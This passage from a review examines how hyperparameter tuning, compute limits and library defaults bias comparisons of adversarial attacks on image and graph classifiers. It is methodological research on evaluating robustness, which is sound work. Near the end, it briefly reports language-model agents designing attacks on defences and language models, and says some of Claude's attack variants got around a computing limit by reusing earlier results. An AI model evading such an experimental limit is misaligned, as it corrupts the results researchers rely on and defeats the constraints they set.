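An exact solver would therefore return the same distance for every c from 0.5 upwards. A real attack takes a limited number of gradient steps, and c affects how quickly it reaches that distance. The table shows the smallest successful δ that plain gradient descent finds when it starts from δ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01.

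| c | Within 50 steps | Within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.6 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

With c = 0.6, the attack needs 89 steps to cross the boundary. With c = 100, the first step overshoots to δ = 2, and the attack spends the next 68 steps coming back. The learning rate has a similar effect. With c = 1, the attack needs 347 steps to cross the boundary at a rate of 0.001, while at a rate of 0.1 it crosses quickly but never gets closer than 0.56.

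The usual binary search for c takes a lot of computation. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) use nine search steps of 1,000 gradient steps each for both the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD. A comparison that fixes c to save computation, as Sheatsley and colleagues' ranking does, puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage.

With κ = 1, the penalty keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 1, which happens when 1 − 2δ = −1, or δ = 1. If c is at least 1, the attack returns δ = 1. The distance has doubled, although the model is the same.

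In general, the attack returns (m + κ)/w when c is large enough. A positive κ is meant for adversarial examples that also have to fool other models, so a comparison of distances should set κ to 0. Saving every misclassified input during the search, as AttackBench's wrapper does, removes much of the extra distance that κ adds, because the search crosses the boundary at 0.5 on its way to 1.

The same values of c and κ also have different effects on different models. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten doesn't change any of its answers. In the example, m becomes 10 and w becomes 20, so the boundary stays at 0.5. But κ = 1 now gives a distance of 0.55 instead of 1, and with κ = 0 the attack needs a c of only 0.05 to succeed, instead of 0.5. Using one κ above 0 for every model would therefore make models with small logits look more robust.

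### The ℓ1 weight of the elastic-net attack

EAD adds an ℓ1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c · penalty + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

After each gradient step, EAD sets every pixel change of at most β to zero and shrinks the larger ones by β. Raising β therefore changes fewer pixels. Chen and colleagues tested several values of β on MNIST, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

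| Attack | Mean ℓ1 | Mean ℓ2 | Mean ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| EAD, β = 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| EAD, β = 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| EAD, β = 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 |

Raising EAD's β from 0 to 0.01 reduces the ℓ1 distance by 40% but increases the ℓ2 distance by 23% and the ℓ∞ distance by 66%. Under ℓ2, EAD is about 1% better than the Carlini-Wagner attack at β = 0.0001 but 21% worse at β = 0.01. A paper that reports only ℓ2 distances could therefore make EAD look weak by using a value of β suited to ℓ1. Brendel and colleagues used β = 0.01 when they tested EAD because they were measuring ℓ1.

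EAD also needs a rule for choosing which successful example to return. The results above use the example with the smallest combined ℓ1 and ℓ2 terms. At β = 0.001, returning the example with the smallest ℓ1 distance instead reduces the mean ℓ1 distance from 17.40 to 14.11 and raises the mean ℓ∞ distance from 0.594 to 0.768. A paper that reports β but not this rule leaves out part of the configuration.

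The effect of β also depends on the rest of the attack. When Chen and colleagues minimised the same objective with Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution, raising β to 0.01 reduced the ℓ1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27.

### How much performance poor settings cost

Brendel and colleagues measured how much poor settings worsen the results of PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and their own new attacks. The new attacks start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move along the decision boundary towards the original image. Their main setting is a trust region, which limits the length of each step.

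The baseline for each attack was the smallest perturbation it found for each image across eight settings and five repetitions of 1,000 steps. Some of these runs were then removed, or the settings were changed.

| Change | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| One setting instead of eight, still with five repetitions | About 4% for all the attacks |
| One setting and one repetition | About 15% to 19% for the new attacks, and similar for PGD and Carlini-Wagner |
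| The same setting for every model | A further 16% for Carlini-Wagner, and none for the new attacks |
| Learning rate ten times off | Almost 50% for Carlini-Wagner |
| Trust region 100 times off | Less than 15% for the new attacks |

Larger errors in the learning rate made the Carlini-Wagner attack fail completely. PGD was less sensitive, but its performance also dropped a lot when the rate was too small.

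The single setting in the first row was probably a good one for each model, since using one setting for all models was a separate test. The 4% loss therefore does not show that an arbitrary setting would work as well. The second row suggests that once the attack had a good setting, repetitions helped more than extra settings. Part of each loss comes from having less computation, because the baseline used 40 runs per image.

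Brendel and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own attacks need little tuning, but their finding about learning rates is plausible because the one-dimensional example behaves the same way. The finding also affects how we should read small differences in published results. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, for example, their ℓ2 attack had a median distance of 0.72, compared with 0.75 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gap was 4% after they had tuned the Carlini-Wagner attack extensively, and a learning rate ten times too high or too low could have made it many times larger.

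### Why some settings are easier to treat fairly

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that moving most settings in one direction makes an attack stronger, and advises choosing the stronger value when in doubt. More steps or restarts make an attack stronger, so an experimenter can raise both for every attack until doubling them no longer changes the results. Then no attack loses because its run was too short, and the experimenter does not need to know the best number in advance.

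This works only if the attack keeps the best result it finds. It is also less certain for attacks whose step sizes depend on the length of the run. A run of 1,000 steps then takes a different path from a run of 500, so it usually does better but is not guaranteed to.

Step size, learning rate and penalty weight each work best at some intermediate value. One poor result does not show whether the value was too low or too high, so the experimenter has to try several. The best value also changes with the model, the budget and the number of steps. An attack's inventors are likely to know roughly which values suit their own method, and may search less carefully when tuning the attacks they compare it with.

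Pooling runs with different values makes such a setting easier to handle. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* runs PGD with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10 and keeps whichever result reduces the correct class's lead the most. Adding a third step size could not make the pooled result worse, so trying more values is like adding restarts. But each value requires another set of runs, and the experimenter still has to decide how many values to try for each attack.

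When total computation is limited, even steps and restarts have to be tuned, because more steps per run mean fewer restarts. With 2,000 queries and two queries per step, PGD can make one run of 1,000 steps or ten runs of 100. The best division can differ from one attack to another.

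## How much tuning should each attack get?

Researchers who compare attacks usually follow one of three policies, each suited to a different question. They run every attack with its default settings, give every attack an equal search for good settings, or try many settings and keep the best result.

| Policy | Question it answers | Attacks it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | How well does the attack work for someone who doesn't tune it? | Those whose authors tuned them on similar models |
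| Equal search | How well does it work after a fixed amount of tuning? | Those with few settings if every attack gets the same number of trials, and those with many if every setting gets the same number of values |
| Best of all settings | How small a perturbation can it find at all? | Those with many settings, because they get more runs |

### Default settings

AttackBench follows the defaults policy. Cinà and colleagues point out that this lets them test new attacks without adjusting any parameters, so they can't misconfigure an attack. The policy also saves compute, since each attack needs only one configuration. The team made an exception for most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which by default take up to 10,000 steps in each of several runs. The benchmark allows only 2,000 passes, so they shortened the search.

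An attack's default settings usually come from the experiments used to develop it. If its developers chose the step size on CIFAR-10 networks, a comparison on CIFAR-10 networks that uses default settings gives it an advantage over an attack developed on MNIST.

An attack can also have different defaults in different libraries. APGD runs once in its original code but five times in the ART library. AttackBench limits the number of passes, and the extra runs use them up before the search reaches smaller budgets. The ART version scored 26% under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, while the original scored 90.9%. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97% with a rescaled margin loss. Cinà and colleagues did not test whether the loss caused this gap.

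Some attacks tune their own settings by default, without the user seeing it. *Foolbox* (2017), which describes another attack library, explains that the library's one-step attack automatically searches for the smallest step that fools the model. More complex attacks tune only some of their settings, to save computation. Someone who ran both with defaults would therefore be comparing a fully tuned simple attack with a partly tuned complex one.

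### An equal search

Tramèr and colleagues note that the best step size and number of steps differ between attacks and between defences. The experimenter therefore has to equalise the search effort rather than use the same values for every attack. Effort can be counted in several ways, such as the total number of trials or the number of values tested per setting. With nine trials, we can test nine values for an attack with one setting, but only three values of each setting for an attack with two. Testing nine values of both would take 81 trials.

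*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduces a new attack and reports a grid search for every attack "to ensure a fair comparison", but the grids differed in size. On MNIST, the new attack's grid had nine step sizes and four momentum values, while PGD's had six learning rates. If the search covered every combination, the new attack got 36 trials and PGD got 6. PGD has no momentum setting, so the two attacks could not simply have shared a grid.

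More tuning trials raise an attack's best measured success rate even when the settings make no difference. Suppose that chance alone gives each trial's success rate a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of 6 independent trials will be about 1.3 points above the true rate and the best of 36 about 2.1 points above it, so two equally good attacks would appear to differ by almost a point.

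### The best result over many settings

Brendel and colleagues ran one of the largest searches of this kind when they introduced their boundary-following attacks in 2019. They compared the new attacks with seven existing ones on six models, under all four metrics, with both targeted and untargeted goals. They ran each attack five times on each of 1,000 images for every setting. The number of settings ranged from 1 for SparseFool, a version of DeepFool that changes few pixels, to 96 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

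They reported median distances under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, they reported robust accuracy at an ε where the best attack left the model about 50% accurate, because attacks are hard to tell apart when accuracy is close to zero or to its value without an attack.

The table shows the median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks. DDN (decoupling direction and norm) is an ℓ2 attack from 2018 that adjusts its budget as it runs.

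| Model | Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's model | MNIST | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Kolter and Wong's model | MNIST | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Distillation defence | MNIST | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Mądry's model | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Logit-pairing defence | ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

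The new attacks matched or beat the others in every test except a targeted ℓ∞ attack on the logit-pairing model. Their largest lead over ordinary PGD under ℓ∞ was 14 percentage points, on ResNet-50. On Mądry's MNIST model, EAD needed ℓ1 perturbations about five times as large as theirs.

A lack of tuning probably does not explain the Carlini-Wagner attack's median of 3.24, since it had 96 settings, while the new attacks had eight in the test of sensitivity to settings. But DDN, an older attack, reached 1.59 on the same model, which already closed most of the gap between 3.24 and the new attack's 1.15. The new attack's median was 28% lower than that of DDN, its best rival.

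This search took a great deal of compute. The table shows how the number of runs grows for an attack with 96 settings. A run is one attempt on one image.

| Search | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1,000 images, one setting, one repetition, one model | 1,000 |
| With five repetitions | 5,000 |
| With 96 settings | 480,000 |
| On six models | 2,880,000 |
| With targeted and untargeted goals | 5,760,000 |
| Under four metrics | 23,040,000 |

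The last row is hypothetical because Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack only under ℓ2. At 1,000 steps each, the 2.88 million runs for a single goal would take 2.88 billion steps. SparseFool, with one setting, needs only 30,000 runs for the same images, models and repetitions.

### One setting per image or one for all

Evaluators who keep the best result can choose one setting for the whole dataset or a different one for each image. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) did both in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, which introduced FMN. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with a different setting or starting point each time. They tried 16 settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack (four penalty weights with four learning rates each) and 10 for DDN (five initial budgets with two run lengths each).

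Per-image tuning kept the smallest perturbation found for each image, while per-dataset tuning used the single setting that worked best over all the images. The table shows the median distances for untargeted attacks on Mądry's MNIST model. BB refers to the 2019 attacks by Brendel and colleagues.

| Metric | Attack | Tuned per image | Tuned per dataset | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | BB | 8 | 152 | 19 times |
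| ℓ0 | FMN | 9 | 33 | 3.7 times |
| ℓ1 | FAB | 3.08 | 225.7 | 73 times |
| ℓ1 | BB | 5.81 | 49.83 | 8.6 times |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 2.95 | 4.18 | 1.4 times |
| ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner | 4.22 | 5.15 | 1.2 times |
| ℓ2 | BB | 1.34 | 1.82 | 1.4 times |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 1.71 | 2.01 | 1.2 times |
| ℓ2 | FAB | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.2 times |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.2 times |

Distance rose the most for FAB under ℓ1 and BB under ℓ0. FAB's median ℓ1 distance of 225.7 is equivalent to changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.29. Under ℓ∞, no attack's distance on this model rose by more than 9%.

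Whether attacks were tuned per image or per dataset also changed which one won in some comparisons. BB narrowly beat FMN under ℓ0 with per-image tuning, but FMN won easily when all images shared one setting. On an undefended MNIST model under ℓ2, FMN won with per-image tuning (1.41 against 1.46 for DDN), but DDN won with per-dataset tuning (1.47 against 1.61 for FMN).

Pintor and colleagues conclude that FMN is less sensitive to its settings than other attacks. The ℓ0 and ℓ1 results support this, but DDN was less sensitive than FMN on the undefended model. The increases also partly reflect the number of attempts per image. Per-image tuning keeps the best of 10 to 16 runs, including runs from different starting points, and fixing one setting reduces that number.

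### Potential and expected performance

Suppose one setting finds distances of 1, 3, 1 and 3 on four images, and another finds 3, 1, 3 and 1. Each setting averages 2, but choosing the better one for each image gives an average of 1. We can only make that choice after trying both, so someone who runs one setting on a new image should expect a distance of about 2.

The average of 1 is still a real result, because all four perturbations fool the model. An attacker who can check the model's answers can also run both settings on a new image, but this takes twice as much computation. Pintor and colleagues report results at 1,000 forward passes, which they call queries, although each per-image result is the best of 10 to 16 runs of about that length. Like the method of Wu and colleagues, per-image tuning on the test images therefore measures what an attack can achieve with the whole search, not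 what to expect from one run.

Choosing one setting for the whole test set is much less optimistic, but it can still favor a setting that happened to do well on those images. Choosing the setting on other images avoids this. Pintor and colleagues tuned FMN and PGD on 20 ImageNet images and tested them on a separate 1,000. FMN succeeded more often in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. For example, it fooled ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images under ℓ2, compared with 61.7% for PGD. The search was small (four step sizes for FMN and six for PGD), and with 20 images a single image changes the success rate by five points, so either attack may have ended up with a poor setting.

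Scionis and colleagues applied the same principle to models by testing their groups of attacks on 13 defences they had not used to build the groups. This matters because a setting chosen on one model may not suit another, as Brendel and colleagues found for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The fairest way to rank attacks is usually to tune each one with the same number of runs, then test its chosen setting on new images. The best result over all settings is more useful for measuring a model's robustness, because each smaller perturbation gives a tighter bound on the true distance.

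### The target needs tuning too

The model under attack has its own settings, such as the learning rate and number of layers. People normally tune these before deploying a model, so an attack's results on an untuned model may be misleading.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing seven attacks on six datasets. Graph neural networks classify items in a network by their features and links. In a citation network, for example, the items are papers and the links are citations. The attacks in this benchmark add or remove a few links to make the model misclassify a chosen item.

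1. Split the items at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
2. Train the model with every combination of settings in a grid, and keep the combination with the highest validation accuracy on unaltered data.
3. Choose 50 test items that the tuned model classifies correctly, including some with many links and some with few.
4. Attack each item, and count the misclassifications.

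Ngo and colleagues used five splits for most datasets and repeated the attacks three times on each split. Some of these attacks require the attacker to train a substitute for the target model, and the researchers tuned these substitutes too.

They report 453,461 experiments, each of which involved training a model, and attribute 354,501 to tuning and 98,960 to testing attacks. Their breakdown adds up to only 432,560, because the tuning total also includes the number of combinations in the grids, and the testing total includes 6,750 planned runs that did not take place. By either count, nearly four fifths of the work went into tuning the models. The grid for one defence had 6 combinations, while the grid for another had 4,374.

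Tuning the target model changed some results considerably. One test used SGA, an attack that searches only the part of the network near its target node, against a type of model called GIN that was trained on the altered network. On two citation datasets, SGA's misclassification rate was on average 15.27 percentage points higher when the model was tuned. But on a third citation dataset, tuning another type of model, GraphSAGE, reduced the success rate of the Nettack attack by 18.5 percentage points when it could change five links.

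Tuning the target model also changed the ranking of attacks. Ngo and colleagues included a simple baseline that picks links without using gradients or a substitute model. Against GraphSAGE trained on the altered network, this baseline fell by an average of 3.2 places out of seven once they tuned the target, so fixed model settings would have made it look much more competitive. Against GCN, the most widely used of these models, no attack moved by more than about half a place on average.

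Image classifiers show a similar effect. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and attacked them in two ways, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack builds adversarial examples on ten other models, while Square Attack sends up to 500 queries to the target and receives its outputs.

| Learning rate in training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, Square Attack |
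|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

The transfer attack is stronger at the two higher learning rates, and Square Attack is stronger at the two lower ones. The order reverses between models with ordinary accuracies of 91% and 89%, which many papers would treat as similar targets. Zimmer and Karame explain that a high learning rate gives a smoother model, on which small input changes have more predictable effects. Adversarial examples made on other smooth models transfer to it more easily, but an attack that searches the target directly needs larger perturbations. Tuning for ordinary accuracy would select a rate near 0.1, where the transfer attack is stronger.

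### What a paper should disclose

Readers cannot judge whether a comparison was fair unless they know how the authors chose the settings. Ngo and colleagues read the original papers on six graph attacks. For four of the attacks, they could not tell whether the authors had tuned the target model. The other two used fixed settings.

A paper that compares attacks should state:

- the settings and values it tried for each attack, including any search inside the library code
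- the number of runs per image, with the steps and restarts in each run
- the loss function, the library and its version
- whether it chose settings per image, per dataset or per model, and by which measure
- which images and models it used for tuning, and whether it used different ones for testing
- how it chose the target model's own settings
- the final settings, and the results with defaults for comparison.

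A comparison should also report how uncertain its results are. Shirian and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for success rates, along with the number of images that each model classified correctly, such as 9,497 of 10,000 for one CIFAR-10 model. They also state that every attack took 100 steps and that APGD and SLIDE had one restart. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval for a success rate of 50% is about plus or minus three percentage points. If one tuned attack leads another by a single point, readers need the results for each image to tell whether the lead is more than chance.

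## Can attacks that configure themselves remove the bias?

Some attacks adjust their own settings while they run, and some programs search for good settings before the attack starts. Both leave the experimenter fewer chances to tune one attack more carefully than another. But somebody has to design the adjustment rule or the search, and the comparison can still be unfair if only one attack benefits from it.

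### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD (APGD) because PGD's results depend heavily on its step size. APGD starts with long steps to explore the whole set of allowed perturbations, then shortens them when progress stalls. The ℓ∞ version works as follows.

1. Set the step size to 2ε, the full width of the range in which each value may move.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point xₖ, and call the result z.
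3. Move to xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁), and pull any value outside the budget back to the limit. The last term is momentum, which repeats a quarter of the previous move.
4. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
5. After halving it, return to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

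- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not risen since then.

The first condition detects steps that are too long. If a step keeps jumping back and forth over the peak, only half of the moves raise the loss. The second condition detects cycles. A search that climbs for four steps and falls back to its starting point on the fifth raises the loss 80% of the time, but its best result never improves. Auto-PGD never lengthens its steps, which is unnecessary because the first one can already cross the whole range.

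Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The fixed versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had the same number of steps. They ran the comparison with three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss, and a new one called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). DLR divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling a model's logits doesn't change it. For example, logits of 5, 4 and 1 give a ratio of 1/4, as do logits of 50, 40 and 10.

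| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The table shows the fixed PGD version that most often did best. The last column is a demanding test because it compares one Auto-PGD run on each model with the best of six PGD runs. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models with misleading gradients, where a constant step size of 2ε worked best.

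On average, though, the step rule lowered robust accuracy by only one or two points, while switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5 points. On one defence, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient rounded to 0. That model's robust accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a targeted version of DLR. The user still had to choose the loss, and the automatic step size could not make up for an unsuitable one.

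### What "parameter-free" means in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was to run both losses, together with two attacks that work differently. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, and Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients. The resulting ensemble, AutoAttack, has these fixed settings:

| Attack | Goal | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class | 1 | 100 steps |
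| Auto-PGD with DLR | A chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 steps |
| FAB | A chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class | 1 | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack tries the attacks in this order and stops at the first success. The order affects the computing time but not the robust accuracy, because an input counts as not robust if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein call the ensemble parameter-free, but they chose its parameters themselves. For example, they chose the targeted version of DLR after testing both versions on defences that they also used to evaluate AutoAttack. The targeted version did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of CIFAR-10). Part of that lead may come from extra computation, since the targeted version had nine target classes while the untargeted version had five restarts. On MNIST, the untargeted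 version did better on six of nine models. Different test models could therefore have led to different defaults.

The nine runs target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave 990 of the 999 on ImageNet untried.

The user must still choose which version of AutoAttack to run, because models that behave randomly need a separate one that averages the gradient over 20 computations at each point. Scionis and colleagues object that users cannot reduce the amount of computation to run a quicker, approximate test or increase it to get a tighter estimate.

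### How the Fast Minimum-Norm attack adapts ε

Auto-PGD still needs a budget ε from the user. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) by Pintor and colleagues changes ε at every step instead, so a single run searches for the smallest perturbation.

1. Start at the original input with ε = 0.
2. Until the first success, estimate how far away the decision boundary is. Set ε to the current size of the perturbation plus the correct class's lead divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
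3. Whenever the current point fools the model, multiply ε by 1 − γ, where γ is a small fraction. If the result is larger than the smallest successful perturbation so far, use that size instead.
4. If the current point fails after an earlier success, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
5. After each update of ε, take a gradient step that reduces the correct class's lead, and pull the perturbation back within ε.

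For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) in the earlier example, the estimate in step 2 immediately gives the exact ℓ2 distance of 0.2. If γ = 0.05 and the attack succeeds at 0.2, it tries 0.19 next, and if that fails, it raises ε to 0.1995. On a neural network, the first estimate is only approximate, and the search moves back and forth across the boundary. γ and the gradient step shrink during the run so that the search settles.

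DDN also adapts ε, but it rescales every perturbation to exactly that size. Pintor and colleagues found this unsuitable for other norms, especially sparse ones. FMN treats ε only as an upper limit, so it works under all four norms.

FMN removes the choice of ε, but the user still chooses the number of steps and the first and last values of both γ and the gradient step.

### An automatic search for FMN's settings

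*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) makes FMN's loss, optimiser and step schedule interchangeable and searches for the best combination for a given model. It keeps the rule for ε fixed because that rule adjusts only one number.

*HO-FMN* (2024) extends this to 12 models and 12 combinations, such as plain gradient descent with cross-entropy and a step size that falls along a cosine curve. It covers only ℓ∞. For each combination, Bayesian optimisation tries 32 sets of values for settings such as the initial step size, using the results so far to predict which values are worth trying next. The search and the final test use separate images.

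The best combination gave robust accuracies 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points below those of default FMN. Compared with Auto-PGD on nine CIFAR-10 models, it was stronger on four, tied on one and weaker on four. *HO-FMN* reports that the tuned attack matched or beat Auto-PGD on all but two models, but that count uses the best of three combinations for each model.

Tuning one combination takes about 35 runs of the attack, so trying all 12 takes about 420, and the search must be repeated for every new model. When only one combination was tuned, FMN needed dozens of extra runs to match an attack that needs no such search. The gain over default FMN is still useful, because a single run of the tuned attack gives the whole robustness curve.

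### Searching over whole attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, search over many kinds of attack at once. Their tool, A³, can change:

- the attack (one of eight, including PGD, Auto-PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack) and its settings
- the loss, including whether it targets a chosen class and whether it uses logits or probabilities
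- the copy of the model on which the attack computes gradients, for example by removing a layer that hides them.

A³ then checks every adversarial example on the original model. The search can also vary Auto-PGD's threshold, normally 75%, between 50% and 90%.

1. Try 64 attacks on 100 images. A statistical model uses the earlier results to suggest each new trial.
2. Test the best 16 attacks on 200 images.
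3. Test the best 4 of those on 400 images, and keep the winner.
4. Run the winner on all the images, then repeat the search on those it failed to fool, until there are three attacks.

To measure how much the settings matter, Yao and colleagues limited the search to four attacks: PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the one-step attack. They compared the result with the best of the same four at library defaults. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and names each defence after its paper's lead authors.

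| Defence | Best default attack | Best attack after search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.1% (Carlini-Wagner) | 47.0% (PGD) | −0.1 |
| Buckman | 13.4% (PGD) | 6.7% (PGD) | −6.8 |
| Das and Lee | 35.9% (DeepFool) | 30.3% (PGD) | −5.6 |
| Metzen | 6.6% (DeepFool) | 6.6% (DeepFool) | 0.0 |
| Guo | 14.5% (PGD) | 8.4% (PGD) | −6.1 |
| Pang | 35.0% (PGD) | 17.3% (PGD) | −17.7 |
| Papernot | 6.9% (Carlini-Wagner) | 6.6% (Carlini-Wagner) | −0.3 |
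| Xiao | 25.4% (PGD) | 14.7% (PGD) | −10.7 |
| Xiao, with adversarial training | 64.7% (one-step) | 62.4% (PGD) | −2.3 |

The average drop is 5.5 percentage points. Yao and colleagues report a drop of "up to 17.3%", but the largest drop in their results is 17.7 points, and 17.3% is the robust accuracy that remained.

The search also changed the ranking. PGD was the best attack on four of the nine models with default settings and on seven after the search. The default runs used 40 steps of ε/40, which can move a value by at most ε. The search typically chose more than 60 steps of about ε/10, which can cover six times that distance. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation, because the search could repeat PGD up to ten times.

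With all eight attacks available, Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On ten of them, A³ lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The two largest gains needed a longer time limit or eight attacks instead of three. On five leading models that rely on adversarial training, the two tools differed by less than 0.1 points. Automatic search therefore helped most with unusual defences, where a fixed set of attacks was less likely to work well.

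One such defence includes a program that rejects suspicious images. Against it, A³ chose a fairly weak version of PGD, which worked because it did not make the model overconfident enough to trigger a rejection. But a search like A³ can only combine the parts its designers gave it, and attacks that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand reduced robust accuracy to 0%, compared with 3.07% for A³.

The finished attacks often ran faster than AutoAttack. But if we add the time for the search, A³ took longer on all 24 defences.

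### Giving every attack the same search

Even when two searches run the same number of trials, their results depend on which options they include. Yao and colleagues quadrupled the search space by adding attacks that move at random and losses with a random sign. With 64 trials, average robust accuracy on eight models rose from 9.96% to 10.30%, so the search found slightly weaker attacks. With 96 trials, accuracy was back to 9.97%. A search with many unhelpful options therefore needs more trials than one whose designers have already removed them.

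*INSEP* (2026), which compares defences for language models, uses the same search for every method it tunes. Each of five defences gets 100 trials, although some have more settings than others.

A search can also overfit the models used to tune the attack. A³ and *HO-FMN* partly avoid this by searching again for every model, which adds computation. Other methods build one ensemble and use it on every model. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to combine attacks from a pool of 32 and choose their settings. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that improve the ensemble most per extra step.

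Scionis and colleagues use nearly the same rule, with queries in place of steps. The ensembles' average optimality scores on the 17 models used to build them and on the 13 test models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, which is good evidence against overfitting to individual models. But it is weaker evidence of how the ensembles would do against a new kind of defence, because seven of the 13 test models share a source with one of the 17 for the same dataset, and all 30 were adversarially trained. The search also sets only the number of queries per run. The existing attacks' other settings stay at their defaults, with one exception under ℓ0, so any advantage from well-chosen defaults remains.

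Many comparisons in 2026 still use fixed settings. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, lists a default step size of 0.007 for ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. That step is 70% of the smallest budget but about 2% of the largest. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) chooses its attack settings by "common practice" and gives fairness as the reason.

Language models can now also do some of the design work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published image defences. The best agent broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of simplified teaching versions but only 13% of the published ones. Much stronger models have since appeared. In *Claudini* (2026), Anthropic's Claude designed attacks on other language models that beat rival attacks whose settings had been tuned automatically,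 but some of its variants got around the computing limit by reusing results from earlier runs.

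## Do equal computing cost and the same attack name make a comparison fair?

A limit on computation makes a comparison fairer only if it measures computation the same way for every attack. Papers often give each attack the same number of steps, but a step of one attack can take more computation than a step of another. Attacks with the same name in two libraries can also find very different perturbations.

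### What a step costs

An ordinary gradient attack makes one forward pass per step to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Cinà and colleagues found that some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack make an extra backward pass. Both attacks need the gradient of the difference between two logits. These versions compute the two logits' gradients separately and then subtract them, but subtracting the logits first would give the same gradient in one backward pass.

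Other attacks restart from new points or repeat the whole search for several penalty weights. The table shows how many steps 2,000 passes allow in each case.

| Type of attack | Passes per step | Runs | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient per step | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Separate gradients for two logits | 3 | 1 | 666 |
| Nine penalty weights | 2 | 9 | 111 |
| Ten perturbation budgets | 2 | 10 | 100 |
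| Ten perturbation budgets, five restarts each | 2 | 50 | 20 |

If every run had 1,000 steps instead, the attack in the last row would make 50 times as many passes as the attack in the first row.

AttackBench therefore limits the number of passes rather than the number of steps. Its wrapper counts passes separately for each image because images in the same batch can reach the limit at different times.

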